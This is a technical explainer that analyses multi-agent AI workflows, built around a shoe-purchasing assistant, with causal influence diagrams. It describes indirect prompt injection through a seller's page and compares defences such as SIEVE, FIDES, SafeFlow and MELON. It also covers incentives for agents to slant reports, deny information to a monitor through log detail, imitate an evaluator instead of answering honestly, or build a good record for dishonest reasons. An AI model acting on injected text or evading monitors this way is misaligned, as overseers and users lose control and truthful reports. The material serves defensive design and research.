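This program always has exactly one answer set. A design passes if both lists are empty. The second list distinguishes an agent that gets the request indirectly from one that doesn't get it at all. The program no longer includes C, but a designer who knows of another input that every agent needs could add a line for it.

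The purchasing assistant has fourteen edges and three decisions, so its diagram takes seventeen facts. The solver prints only `no_link("B")` and `no_link("K")`. The request (I) has a path to all three decisions, but it reaches the buyer (B) and the checker (K) only through the researcher's report. Muhia's original rules would return "unsatisfiable" both before and after the designer added edges from I to B and from I to K, because the diagram has no node C. With the corrected rules, the solver reports no missing links once the designer adds those two edges.

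The designer has to judge whether each entry on the list is a fault. An agent that only picks a delivery slot, for example, doesn't need the shoe size. The list can also miss faults. If the checker is a fixed script, K is a chance node and the program skips it, but a script that compares the price with the user's limit needs the request as much as a trained model would.

Missing inputs occur in real software. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, collected 861 bug reports from 13 frameworks for building agent workflows and classed 783 of them as faults in a workflow's logic. One of their six recurring categories is a nested workflow that never receives a required input. In a case from Microsoft's Agent Framework, a developer connected a nested workflow to the step after it but left its request input unconnected. Neither workflow looks wrong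 on its own, which is a good reason to repeat the check after separate teams join their parts of a diagram.

But checking links alone will miss most workflow bugs. Chen and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter are visible in the links. The rest depend on how a step behaves, for example whether it can run without a given input, or what happens when two agents write to the same place at once. The estimate covers only bugs that leave some sign in the workflow's code, not cases where the model did a poor job. Their tool, APSIS, adds labels for behaviour to the graph. On 135 faulty workflows and their corrected versions, it found 84% of the bugs, and 91% of its warnings were right. Without the labels, it would have missed 46 of the bugs it found.

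### Untrusted text that reaches a purchase

A designer can use the same path rules to find the opposite fault, where text from a stranger influences an action with consequences. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that an agent will read while working, such as a web page or an email. For example, a dishonest seller might write on the page that shopping assistants should describe these shoes as meeting every requirement. If the researcher does so, the buyer and the checker act on the seller's words without having read the page.

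Four more facts and rules find such routes:

```
untrusted("T").
consequential("B"). consequential("K").
exposed(X, D) :- untrusted(X), consequential(D), path(X, D).
#show exposed/2.
```

The buyer's choice and the checker's approval both count as consequential, because an order needs both. The solver prints `exposed("T", "B")` and `exposed("T", "K")`. Every route from the page (T) to either decision passes through the report (R). Links from the request to the buyer and the checker give both agents a chance to notice that the report doesn't fit the request, but they don't change the solver's result, because the page still influences both agents.

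R still counts as untrusted text under the usual rule in security work, even though one of the designer's own agents wrote it. *SPA* (2026), for example, treats a language model's output as no more trustworthy than its inputs, so a summary of an untrusted email is itself untrusted. Older tools for tracking untrusted data don't transfer well to agents. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that agents routinely paraphrase, summarise or translate an attacker's text, and that the text can also affect which tool an agent uses next, in which case the action may contain none of the attacker's words. A directed path covers all these cases because it stands for any kind of influence.

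However, the check flags nearly every useful design. For example, an assistant that buys shoes based on a web page needs a path from the page to the purchase. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), a paper on analysing agent programs, therefore treats a sensitive operation as a place to start looking rather than a vulnerability in itself, since the program may validate the input or require authorisation first.

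A designer can also check whether every route to the action passes through a guard. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts the workflow graph from code written in any of four agent frameworks. To test whether a human has to approve every sensitive action, the tool deletes the approval steps and looks for a remaining route from the start to the action. When it finds a fault in the graph, it can print a route that demonstrates the fault, which is more helpful than only naming a decision. The checks take less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. However, the paper leaves prompt injection out of scope.

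The purchasing assistant passes this kind of test if the checker counts as the guard, because no order goes out without the checker's approval. But the checker gets information about the shoes only through R, so text that misleads the buyer can also mislead the checker. A designer therefore needs to know what can reach the guard as well as whether one exists. The two tests also need different diagrams. In a workflow graph, where an edge means "this step comes next", the checker comes between the buyer and the order. In the causal influence diagram, the buyer's choice (B) has its own edge to the user's satisfaction (S), so deleting the checker's node (K) leaves the route T → R → B → S open, even though nothing can arrive without approval.

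### Enforcing the rules while the system runs

A graph can show that the page can influence the purchase, but not whether it did so improperly in a particular case. Several recent defences check each action as the system runs.

In *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns the user's instruction and descriptions of the available tools into an "intent graph" before the agent does anything. The graph's nodes are the tool calls the task should need, and its edges show which call may follow which. The graph also records where each argument of a call should come from. The source may be a fixed value in the instruction (such as a payment of $50), a particular field in an earlier result, or a whole earlier result when the relevant part can't be known in advance.

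Ordinary code then compares each proposed action with the graph. An action goes ahead if it matches exactly one expected call and all its arguments have the expected values. For the purchasing assistant, the graph might contain one order, with a quantity of one and an item number taken from the catalogue. If text on the page led the buyer to order a gift card as well, that order would not go ahead because it matches nothing in the graph. The check would not catch a false claim about the fit of the shoes, since the resulting order would still match the graph.

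When an action doesn't match, or the code can't determine whether it does, SIEVE computes a score between 0 and 1. The score gives a weight of 0.7 to a language model's judgement of whether the user's task requires the action, and 0.1 each to relevance to the request, reliability of the source and low risk. SIEVE approves the action at 0.8 or above, blocks it at 0.5 or below, and otherwise asks the user. Even an action with full marks on the other three factors needs about 0.71 from the language model for approval, so in the unclear cases security again depends mostly on a model's judgement.

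The current version of the paper reports tests on two benchmarks. In AgentLure, the right action depends on what the agent finds during the task. Of 320 attacks, 33.1% succeeded with no defence and 5.94% with SIEVE, and the agent using SIEVE still completed 97.5% of tasks when it wasn't under attack. The attack success rate was 7.5% when the attacker knew the scoring rules. Another defence, IPIGuard, holds the agent to a plan made in advance. It reduced the attack success rate to 2.81%, but the agent completed only 42.5% of tasks, which is a strong argument against treating the graph as a rigid plan. On AgentDojo, where the user usually spells out the action, SIEVE reduced the average attack success rate from 11.99% to 0.34%.

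Liang and colleagues found that in all 19 attacks that succeeded in the main AgentLure test, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an outside document, and the attacker had completely replaced those instructions. In one case, the user asked for the action item in a calendar event, which the attacker had changed to sharing a budget file with an outsider. An intent consistency check would find nothing wrong, because the agent sees the user's request, but under that request untrusted text determines the action. Without an authenticated copy of the original event, the defence cannot tell that the event has changed, and perhaps the user can't either.

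Another approach is to stop untrusted text from influencing which actions the agent takes. *CaMeL* (2025) separates control flow (which actions happen and in what order) from data flow (the values passed between them). *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes CaMeL as restricting how external data can influence the agent's behaviour. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the central technique in both CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES is to put tool results that contain untrusted data into variables. The planning model receives each variable's name but not the text inside it.

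*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted. If the planning model needs information from an untrusted text, it can send a question to a second, quarantined model, which reads the text but has no tools. The answer goes into another variable, also labelled untrusted. Before any consequential action, ordinary code checks whether untrusted data has affected the choice of action, and stops the action if it has.

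Applied strictly, this would stop the purchasing assistant from ever buying on the basis of a web page. Costa and colleagues suggest a compromise where the quarantined model may answer only yes or no, or choose from a short list, and the planner may see the answer. A deceptive page could then cause a false "yes" and leave the user with the wrong shoes, but it couldn't supply a new delivery address. The exposure check would still list the buyer, because the diagram doesn't show whether an edge carries one bit or a whole page.

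They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the yes-or-no device. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded. With the label checks on, none succeeded against either FIDES or the ordinary agent. So the label checks provide the security, and hiding text in variables helps the agent get more work done under those checks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody attacks.

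| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES loses nearly half of the banking and Slack tasks, often because the task is to follow instructions in a file. A stronger model reduces some of the losses. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. The perfect security result deserves some caution because the team marked as untrusted exactly the types of data used by at least one attack in the benchmark, while a designer has to label data without knowing where attacks will come from.

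Both of these defences protect a single agent, whereas *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tracks labels across several. It aims to stop harmful tasks that are split into steps that each look innocent. For example, one agent reads a file containing a password, another rewrites it, and a third emails the result. SafeFlow passes the labels along with every message and holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the whole path. Across four benchmarks, it cut the average success rate of attacks from 69.3% to 12.7%. The best of three defences that inspect one prompt or action at a time cut it to 27.5%, which suggests that checking whole paths is worth the effort. The workflows had three to ten nodes, about the size of the purchasing assistant. When Dai and colleagues reworded the requests using known jailbreaks, between 19.1% and 32.3% of attacks succeeded. A language model assigns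 the initial labels, so if it labels something wrongly, the fixed rules applied afterwards can fail.

### What a request link costs and what it leaves open

If every agent should see the request, the designer can send it to all of them, but each new link gives one more component access to any private information in the request. Someone shopping for shoes, for example, may mention a medical condition, a home address or who the present is for.

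The labels in FIDES can show how far this spreads. A confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data, and only people who may read both of two sources may read anything derived from them. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both. In the purchasing assistant, a link from I to B means any note the buyer sends to the shop could draw on the full request, including the medical condition, which the shop has no right to read.

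The link also gives the same agent both private data and untrusted text. The researcher already has both, since it sees I and T. As long as it can only write a report, it cannot send the request directly to an outsider. If it could open web addresses of its choice, a hostile page could contain instructions to include the user's details in one. The buyer deals with the shop directly, so giving it the full request could create the same risk, with the page's instructions arriving through R.

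A reasonable compromise is to split I into parts and link each decision only to the parts it needs. The price limit, the size and the type of shoe could go to all three agents, and the medical details could be left out unless they affect the choice. The designer then runs the check on each part separately. This takes some judgement, because a detail that looks irrelevant may matter, such as the condition that makes the user need wide shoes.

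Even if every link is in place, the diagram shows only that the request is available to each agent. The buyer may receive the price limit and still base its choice on the report alone. Its score determines whether it has a reason to use the limit as well. With a working model, a designer can test whether the buyer uses the request by changing the request, keeping the report the same, and checking whether the buyer's choice changes.

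A defence called MELON applies a similar test at run time. According to Liang and colleagues, it hides the user's request, runs the agent again and compares the tool calls. If the agent makes the same call without the request, something other than the request probably prompted it. In their comparison on AgentDojo, 0.16% of attacks got past MELON, fewer than got past SIEVE. But when nobody attacked the agent, it completed 72% of its tasks with MELON and 90% with no defence. The second run also adds computation to every task.

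## Finding what each agent gains from knowing or influencing something

A designer can often tell from the diagram whether an agent that sees the user's request has any reason to use it. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, gives graph tests that identify which variables an agent could gain from seeing, has reason to respond to, would benefit from controlling, and has both the reason and the ability to influence.

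The tests apply to diagrams with one decision, so a designer has to study the agents one at a time, holding the others' policies fixed. When the designer studies the buyer in the purchasing assistant, the researcher's report (R) and the checker's approval (K) behave like chance nodes, and the buyer's choice (B) is the only decision left. The designer can also remove the other agents' scores, because they don't affect the buyer's score. If a test shows that something is useless to the buyer, it is useless under any fixed policies the other agents might have. The tests don't cover how agents adjust to one another.

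### Value of information

The value of information of a variable X is the highest average score the agent could get with a link from X to its decision, minus the highest it could get without that link. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives the example of an agent that earns 1 for calling a fair coin correctly. If the agent sees the coin, it always earns 1. If it doesn't, it averages 0.5 whatever it does, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5. If the coin affected the score only through the agent's call, seeing it would be worth nothing.

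For the graph test, the designer adds the link from X to the decision D, if it isn't there already, and checks whether

X ⊥ U | D and the agent's other observations,

where ⊥ means "d-separated from" and U stands for the agent's utility nodes downstream of D. (Utility nodes that the decision can't affect don't count, because knowing about them can't help the agent choose.) If the condition holds, X has no value of information. The test doesn't apply to variables downstream of the decision, since a link from one of them would create a cycle.

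The test works because an agent can act as if a useless observation always had the same value and still score just as well. Given the decision and the other observations, the real value has no bearing on the score. Fixing the value therefore turns any optimal policy that uses the observation into an equally good one that ignores it. Other optimal policies may still use the observation, for instance to choose between equally good options.

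A designer can use the test to remove useless information links from a diagram. Everitt and colleagues do this for a university that predicts applicants' grades and sees each applicant's gender and high school. The predictions are scored on accuracy. In their hypothetical cohort, race affects which high school a person attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grade. Gender affects none of these.

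Gender's only edge goes to the prediction. Knowing the prediction blocks the path from gender through the prediction to accuracy. Another path runs from gender to the prediction, back to the high school, and on through education and grade to accuracy. The prediction is a collider on this path, so knowing it opens the path there, but knowing the high school closes it again. Gender is therefore useless to the predictor, and we remove its link. The high school keeps its link because the path from it through education and grade to accuracy contains nothing the predictor knows, and so is open. The graph left after removing all the useless links is called the minimal reduction.

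When the graph has a single decision, the designer can test every link on the original graph and remove all the useless ones at once. If an agent has two copies of the same document, each is redundant given the other, but removing both would hurt the agent. The test keeps both links because the graph doesn't show that the copies are identical.

### Response incentives

An agent can have a reason to respond to something it never sees directly. A policy responds to X if setting X by hand would change the agent's decision in some circumstances, with outside randomness held fixed. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to it. This requires a directed path from X to the decision in the graph's minimal reduction, because a change in X can reach the decision only along the arrows, and if it arrives only through useless observations, some optimal policy won't react.

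*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains why this differs from value of information. A pilot whose altitude sensors are broken would benefit from knowing the altitude but cannot respond to it.

In the grade predictor example, by contrast, race has no value of information, because it is related to the grade only through the high school, which the predictor already observes. Yet the path from race through high school to the prediction remains in the minimal reduction, so the predictor may have a response incentive on race. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive exists exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that a change to the person's race would change the prediction. If the university withholds the high school from the predictor, the incentive disappears, but race gains value of information, so the predictor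 would have a use for race if another input revealed it.

A response incentive can also be desirable. For example, a designer wants a system to respond to its shutdown button. If the minimal reduction has no path from the button to the system's decision, at least one optimal policy does not respond to the button.

### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

X has value of control for an agent if the agent could raise its best expected score by choosing the rule that determines X as well as its own policy. The graph test checks for a directed path from X to the agent's score in the minimal reduction. Such a path may let the agent raise its score directly, or it may run through the agent's own decision, so that controlling X can give the agent better information. The test uses the minimal reduction because a path that enters the decision through a useless observation offers neither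 benefit.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over something only if it would benefit from influencing it and is able to do so. Agents can't control most of what they would like to. Carey, Langlois and colleagues give the example of a chess program, which would benefit if its opponent resigned at once but may have no way of making that happen.

Their example for the definition is a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and cares about the students' test results. Going online affects the results directly, and also indirectly by changing attendance. To isolate the indirect effect, imagine that the lecture is not online but attendance is what it would have been if the lecture were online. If the expected results differ from the usual ones, the lecturer's influence on attendance matters. In general, write X_d for the value X would take if the agent chose d. There is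 an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U with X set to X_d | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

for some alternative decision d and some observations the agent might have.

The graph test for an instrumental control incentive on X is whether a directed path runs from the decision through X to the score. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X_d is the same as X. If no path leads from X to the score, changing X doesn't affect the score. Student illness has value of control because it affects attendance, but the lecturer has no instrumental control incentive on it because the lecturer's decision doesn't affect who falls ill.

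Everitt and colleagues apply both tests to the content recommender that is scored on clicks. In their diagram, posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. The user's original opinions influence both the estimate of them that the recommender sees and the opinions the user holds after seeing the posts. Every variable except the decision has value of control, including the original opinions, which the recommender can't change. Only the later opinions and the clicks lie on a directed path from the posts to the score, so only they can have an instrumental control incentive.

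In a made-up example, political posts get 60 clicks per hundred from a polarised user and 30 from a moderate one, while apolitical posts get 40 from a moderate user. The user starts out moderate, and political posts polarise them, so the recommender's best policy is to show political posts, for 60 clicks. If it showed political posts but the user had the moderate opinions that apolitical posts would have left them with, it would get only 30. Because the two results differ, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinions. If posts couldn't change opinions, its best policy would be to show apolitical posts, for 40 clicks.

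The definition of an instrumental control incentive covers only influence that helps the agent raise its score. If the posts kept users up late, but lack of sleep had no effect on clicks, the agent would have no such incentive on sleep, although the users would still be tired. A designer who cares about sleep has to look for directed paths from the agent's decision node to the sleep node, whether or not those paths continue to a score.

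In the diagram, scoring the recommender on predicted clicks removes its incentive to influence the user's opinions but leaves an incentive to choose posts with high predicted clicks. Everitt and colleagues add that the prediction must be for the original user, as they were before earlier posts affected them, and suggest training the prediction model on posts offered individually. Kenton and colleagues' objection to this kind of repair shows that the operator cannot use the ordinary diagram to check whether the prediction meets this requirement.

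### What "sound and complete" means

All four tests are sound and complete for diagrams with one decision. Soundness means that if a test rules out an incentive, the incentive cannot arise under any probabilities and payoffs that fit the graph. Completeness means that if a test allows an incentive, the incentive does arise under some probabilities and payoffs that fit the graph, though not necessarily those in the designer's system.

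For the coding agent that runs or rejects scripts, the diagram has an edge from the script to the safety score, so the script can have value of information under the test. With the heavy penalty for harmful scripts, reading the script raises the agent's best average from 0.5 to 0.9, so the value of information is 0.4. With the light penalty, the best policy is to run every script, which the agent can do without reading any of them, so the value of information is zero.

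A clean result is therefore more useful to a designer than a warning. It needs no numbers and holds however they later change, provided the graph is right and the agent behaves optimally (trained systems may not pursue their score at all). A warning only identifies something to investigate and doesn't show how strong the incentive is. Because the test is complete, any graph test that ruled out more would sometimes be wrong.

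Completeness was the harder half to prove for value of information. The proof has to show that X can help the agent choose, not just that X can carry information about the score. If good weather adds a point to an agent's score whatever the agent does, knowing the weather helps predict the score but doesn't help the agent choose. Everitt and colleagues say that an attempted proof from 1999 overlooked this distinction. Their own proof constructs a case in which X helps, by giving the agent a point if its decision matches a hidden random bit. In the simplest case, X is a copy of the bit. If the path from X to the score contains a collider, the agent's other observation shows only whether X and the bit are equal, so the agent needs X as well to work out the bit. In either case the agent averages 1 if it sees X and 0.5 if it doesn't.

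### What the tests find in the purchasing assistant

The researcher earns a point when the checker approves. Two directed paths lead from its report (R) to its score, R → K → score and R → B → K → score, so it may gain by influencing the buyer's choice (B) and the checker's approval (K). Neither path includes how well the result suits the user (S). The only edge out of S goes to the checker's score, so the researcher has no instrumental control incentive to make the result suit the user better or worse.

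The tests also show that the researcher could ignore both of its inputs. For the typed request (I), conditioning on the report (R) blocks the paths I → R → K and I → R → B → K. The other paths from I to the researcher's score all pass through S, for example I ← P → S ← K → score, where P is what the user wants. S is a collider on these paths, and the researcher doesn't observe S or anything downstream of it, so the paths are closed. The same reasoning applies to the web page (T), which connects to S through the quality of the offer (Q). The tests therefore remove both information links, which leaves no response incentive on the request or the page.

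The buyer and the checker see neither the request nor the page, so a given report has the same chance of approval whatever the user asked for and whatever the shoes are like. The researcher could find the report that gets approved most often and send it every time.

The buyer also earns a point for approval and sees only R. Suppose the designer gives it the request too. Knowing B blocks I → B → K, and knowing R blocks I → R → K. Knowing B opens the collider on I → B ← R → K, but knowing R closes that path. Every path through S is closed as before. The buyer could therefore ignore the request without losing anything. If the checker approves 90% of orders that come with a glowing report, ordering the $140 shoes has a 90% chance of earning a point whether the user's limit is $100 or $200. If the designer added only the link from I to B, the buyer would pass the intent check from the previous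 section but still have no reason to respect the limit.

The report has value of information for the buyer because the checker also sees it and may approve only choices that agree with it. The buyer may therefore respond to what the user wants through the indirect route P → I → R → B, but only if the researcher passes the information on, which the researcher has no reason to do.

The checker's score, by contrast, rises with S. The path I ← P → S → score is open even when the checker knows R, B and K, so the checker could gain from seeing the request. A second path, I → R ← T ← Q → S → score, is also open because knowing the report opens the collider at R. For example, if the report states that the shoes are within the user's budget, the checker learns something about their price only if it knows the budget. The page could also be valuable to the checker, through T ← Q → S.

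Suppose the designer adds the link from I to K. The path I → K → score is open for both the researcher and the buyer, because neither knows K when it decides. If the checker starts to refuse orders over the limit, both agents have a reason to take the limit into account.

| Information | Before the checker sees I | After the checker sees I |
|---|---|---|
| The request, for the researcher | useless | possibly useful |
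| The page, for the researcher | useless | useless |
| The request, for the buyer | useless | possibly useful |
| The report, for the buyer | possibly useful | possibly useful |

The page remains useless to the researcher because the new link doesn't change the paths from T. The checker can now compare the report with the request, but not with the page. To get approval, the researcher could read the limit in the request and report a price just below it, whatever the page shows.

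The designer can use value of control to list abilities they should think twice about granting. The buyer would benefit from controlling the page's text, since T → R → K → score is a directed path, but it currently can't affect the page. If the designer gave the buyer an account that could post reviews on the page before the researcher reads the page, the diagram would have a path from the posting decision through T to the buyer's score, and an instrumental control incentive could follow.

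### Agents with several decisions

If an agent makes several decisions, examining one while holding the others fixed can miss its best options, because the agent could change several decisions together. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the value-of-information test to many diagrams with several decisions. A diagram is soluble if the decisions can be ordered so that the agent can find its best rule for each one without knowing which rules it followed earlier. This is always possible if the agent remembers all its past decisions and observations, and sometimes possible if it forgets some of them.

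For soluble diagrams, the designer removes useless information links one at a time and repeats the test after each removal, because removing one link can make another useless. Suppose an assistant reads a request, writes a note about it, and then sees both the request and the note when it makes a purchase. The note adds no information beyond the request, so the designer removes the link from the note to the purchase. The note then has no effect on anything, so the assistant had no reason to read the request when writing it, and the designer removes the link from the request to the note too. The order of removal doesn't affect the final graph. A variable can have value of information for a decision if and only if the link between them remains in the final graph.

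Proving this was harder than proving the single-decision case because a later decision can make an earlier observation unnecessary. Suppose the agent should match a random bit X, which it observes before both of its decisions. It can match X with the later decision alone, so it gains nothing from observing X before the earlier one. Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this by adding a second task. The earlier decision determines which bit of a hidden two-bit string the agent sees before the later decision. The agent then earns a point for correctly reporting one bit and its position. It can be sure only of the bit it saw, so its answer reveals the earlier decision, and the score can include a second point if that decision matched X. The agent can earn both points every time only if it observes X before the earlier decision.

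The result doesn't cover the value of remembering a past decision. If an agent's score depends on two of its decisions matching, the graph test keeps the link from the first to the second, but the agent doesn't need that link because it could choose the same answer for both in advance. Van Merwijk and colleagues added their test to pycid, an open-source program for working with these diagrams. They left the other three incentives, and diagrams with several agents, to later work.

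The 2024 paper by Carey and colleagues deals with diagrams that are not soluble. In its main example, an agent sees a coin when it makes its first decision. When it makes its second, it sees only the first decision and has to match the coin. The agent can use its first decision to record how the coin landed and score 1 every time. If it forgets that decision, it averages 0.5. A criterion that Lee and Bareinboim published in 2020 can identify some useless links in such diagrams. Carey and colleagues prove that one of its conditions is necessary, in the sense that information can be valuable in a wide class of graphs where that condition fails. They leave open whether the whole criterion is complete.

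This matters for the purchasing assistant because the researcher and the buyer earn the same points, so a designer could treat them as one agent with two decisions. The original diagram is then soluble, and the researcher's links from the request and the page are still removed. If the checker sees the request but the buyer doesn't, the diagram is no longer soluble, because the report could carry the user's price limit in code and the buyer would have to know the researcher's rule to read it. Giving the buyer the request as well makes the diagram soluble again.

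### A proof about a class of training methods

A diagram can also support a conclusion about many designs at once. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers developers who want an AI system to answer questions honestly, even about facts the developers can't check. An answer is honest if it is the one the system considers most likely, and truthful if it is correct. The paper proves that for a sufficiently capable system with enough information, the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding correct answers therefore seems a promising way to get honesty, but it requires someone to judge which answers are correct.

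The paper's diagram has a node for the true answer, a decision node for the system's answer and a node for the evaluator's answer. The system earns 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's and 0 otherwise. If the evaluator sometimes makes mistakes in training that the system can predict from what it sees, every system that optimises its score will give the evaluator's wrong answer in those cases, even though it knows that answer is wrong.

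The paper's main result is that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. A guarantee would require the evaluator to be right in every situation outside training as well. In the paper's example, a system learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. After training, it is given code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. A system that learned to report whether code is correct and one that learned to predict the engineer's label would have behaved identically in training, with perfect scores, and would differ only on the new code. If the training method does not favour either of two equally capable systems, it may produce the one that imitates the engineer.

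The proof assumes that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables and that each question asks for the value of one of them. The result about predictable mistakes also assumes that the system's answer affects the world only through its score and that the best policy depends on the environment. The main result doesn't need these two conditions, but it relies heavily on indifference, meaning that the training method doesn't favour any solution over another. Real training methods do favour some solutions, and they might favour honest ones. The paper defines indifference by what the developers know, so the result only rules out certainty that the system will be honest. An honest system could still result, and developers who could inspect a system's internal workings might have grounds to prefer one system to another.

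The main result would apply to the researcher if the operator trained it separately, by comparing its answers about shoes with an employee's. The employee might judge every training page correctly and still be fooled later by a more skilful seller. Nobody could tell from the researcher's training record whether it had learned to describe the shoes or to predict what the employee would believe about them.

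## Finding failures that arise between agents

The single-agent tests hold the other agents' policies fixed, but agents that learn will adjust to one another. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, gives the example of a supply chain. When something disrupts one firm's production, the effect on the whole chain depends on how the other firms adapt and whether they know about the disruption.

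The purchasing assistant has the same problem. Suppose the operator retrains the checker to be stricter. Once the researcher has learned what the stricter checker approves, it will write different reports, and the checker's new policy may no longer be the best one for judging them. A designer who works out the checker's policy first and then the researcher's will have to work out the checker's again.

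### Which agents need to know one another's policies

Koller and Milch's concept of strategic relevance picks out these dependencies. As Hammond and colleagues restate it, a decision D′ is relevant to a decision D if some rule for D is optimal under one set of policies but stops being optimal when only the rule for D′ changes. (A further condition deals with situations that have no chance of arising.)

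In their example, two driverless taxis from rival companies choose in turn whether to wait outside an expensive hotel or a cheap one. Guests at the expensive hotel tip better, but two taxis outside the same hotel compete for its guests. The second taxi sees where the first has parked, so it doesn't need to know the first taxi's policy. The first taxi's best choice does depend on the second's policy, since if the second always waits at the expensive hotel, the first should take the cheap one. Because only the second taxi's policy is relevant to the other's decision, we can work out the second taxi's best reply to each choice and then choose for the first.

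The graph test for relevance treats the other agent's policy as something the agent might learn. To test whether D′ is relevant to D, add a new node D̂′ whose only edge goes into D′. This node stands for the rule behind D′. Then check whether

D̂′ ⊥ U | D and everything the agent sees at D,

where U again stands for the agent's utility nodes downstream of D. If the condition holds, D′ is irrelevant to D under any numbers that fit the graph. If it fails, D′ is relevant under some numbers.

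The purchasing assistant has six pairs to test.

| Agent | Does it need the policy of … | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | the buyer? | yes | B̂ → B → K → researcher's score is open |
| Researcher | the checker? | yes | K̂ → K → researcher's score is open |
| Buyer | the researcher? | no | every path is closed at R or S |
| Buyer | the checker? | yes | K̂ → K → buyer's score is open |
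| Checker | the researcher? | yes | R̂ → R ← I ← P → S → checker's score is open |
| Checker | the buyer? | no | every path is closed at B or R |

The path from R̂ to the checker's score is open because R is a collider on it and the checker sees R. This means that a glowing report means little to the checker if the researcher always writes one. The buyer can ignore the researcher's reasons for writing the report because it earns its point when the checker approves, and once the buyer has the report, those reasons have no bearing on approval. The checker can ignore the buyer's policy because the buyer knows only the report, which the checker also reads.

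A relevance graph has one node for each decision and an arrow for each dependency. Authors differ on the direction of the arrows. In this one, an arrow means "needs the policy of":

```
researcher → buyer → checker → researcher
researcher → checker
```

The first line is a cycle through all three agents, so there is no agent for a designer to start with. Hammond and colleagues group decisions that depend on one another in a cycle. The groups themselves never form a cycle, so a designer can work through them one after another. This saves a great deal of work in a large system with small groups, but it doesn't help here because all three decisions fall into one group.

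The same test, applied to chance nodes, shows which probabilities an agent needs to know. The checker needs to know those for what users want (P) and how good the offers are (Q), but the researcher and the buyer need neither once they know the other agents' policies. These two agents could therefore do their jobs perfectly, as measured by their own scores, without knowing anything about shoes or the people who buy them.

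Adding links can change the relevance graph in unexpected ways. If the checker also sees the request and the page, it no longer needs to know the researcher's policy, since it can judge the offer from the same material. But the buyer now does, because it has to guess from the report what the checker has read, and the right guess depends on how the researcher writes reports. If the buyer sees the request and the page as well, the cycle disappears, and the designer can settle the checker's policy first, then the buyer's, then the researcher's. This would also expose all three agents directly to the seller's text.

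### Four reasons to care about a choice

A relevance graph shows which agents to study together but not what might go wrong between them. Pfeffer and Gal (2007) come closer to showing this in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*. They describe four patterns of paths, called reasoning patterns, that give an agent a reason to care which option it picks. In *Identifying Reasoning Patterns in Games*, Antos and Pfeffer (2008) present a program that finds these patterns.

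The simplest is direct effect. An agent's decision D has a direct effect if a directed path leads from D to the agent's own score without passing through any other decision. The corresponding design fault is a score that an agent can raise without anyone else's consent. For example, a design would have this fault if a buyer earned a point for every order and no checker had to approve the orders.

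The other three patterns work through a second agent. Each requires a directed path from D to the second agent's decision N, with no decision in between, and a directed path from N to the first agent's score. The first agent can therefore influence the second agent's decision, which can affect the first agent's score. Each pattern also has its own additional condition.

In manipulation, there is also a directed path from D to the second agent's score that avoids N. The first agent changes what is at stake for the second, so that the second has an incentive to do what suits the first. A buyer could do this by paying a non-refundable deposit before asking for approval. The checker would then have to choose between approving mediocre shoes and making the user lose the deposit.

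Signalling requires a variable C that is upstream of the first agent's decision D and matters to both agents. One path must run from D back through C to the second agent's score and be open given what the second agent sees. Another must connect C to the first agent's score without passing through D. The first agent can then choose its action to lead the second to a conclusion about C that suits the first. The fault to look for is slanted reporting. For example, a testing agent might play down a defect because a worried reviewer would give it more work.

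In revealing or denying, an agent doesn't know C but controls how well another agent can observe it. The path from D to the second agent's score starts with an arrow out of D and passes through a node where arrows converge. The second agent observes either that node or one of its effects. An example is D → log ← C → score, where the second agent reads the log. An agent that decides how detailed its activity log is can keep information from a monitor without knowing what the monitor would have found.

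In manipulation, signalling and revealing or denying, any path except the one from D to N may pass through other decisions, but only if each of those decisions is itself part of a pattern. Otherwise the influence would depend on an agent that has no reason to pass it on.

One of Antos and Pfeffer's examples has several patterns at once. An employer offers a worker a price for a task, the worker makes a high or low effort, and then they repeat the process. Good workers prefer high effort and bad ones prefer low effort, but the employer can't see which kind a worker is. The first result changes the worker's reputation, and the employer bases the second offer on that reputation.

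All four decisions have direct effects. The employer manipulates the worker by offering a higher price. A bad worker can manipulate the employer by working hard the first time, getting a generous second offer and then slacking. A good worker can also work hard the first time, to signal its type. The employer has a reason to make only a moderate first offer, because if the offer is very high, everybody works hard and the employer learns nothing about the worker. This last pattern, an instance of revealing, is easy to miss.

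The example applies quite directly to an AI agent that earns wider permissions through a good record on small tasks. The graph contains both the honest and the dishonest reason for a good record, but it can't show which one a particular agent is acting on.

### What the four patterns cover

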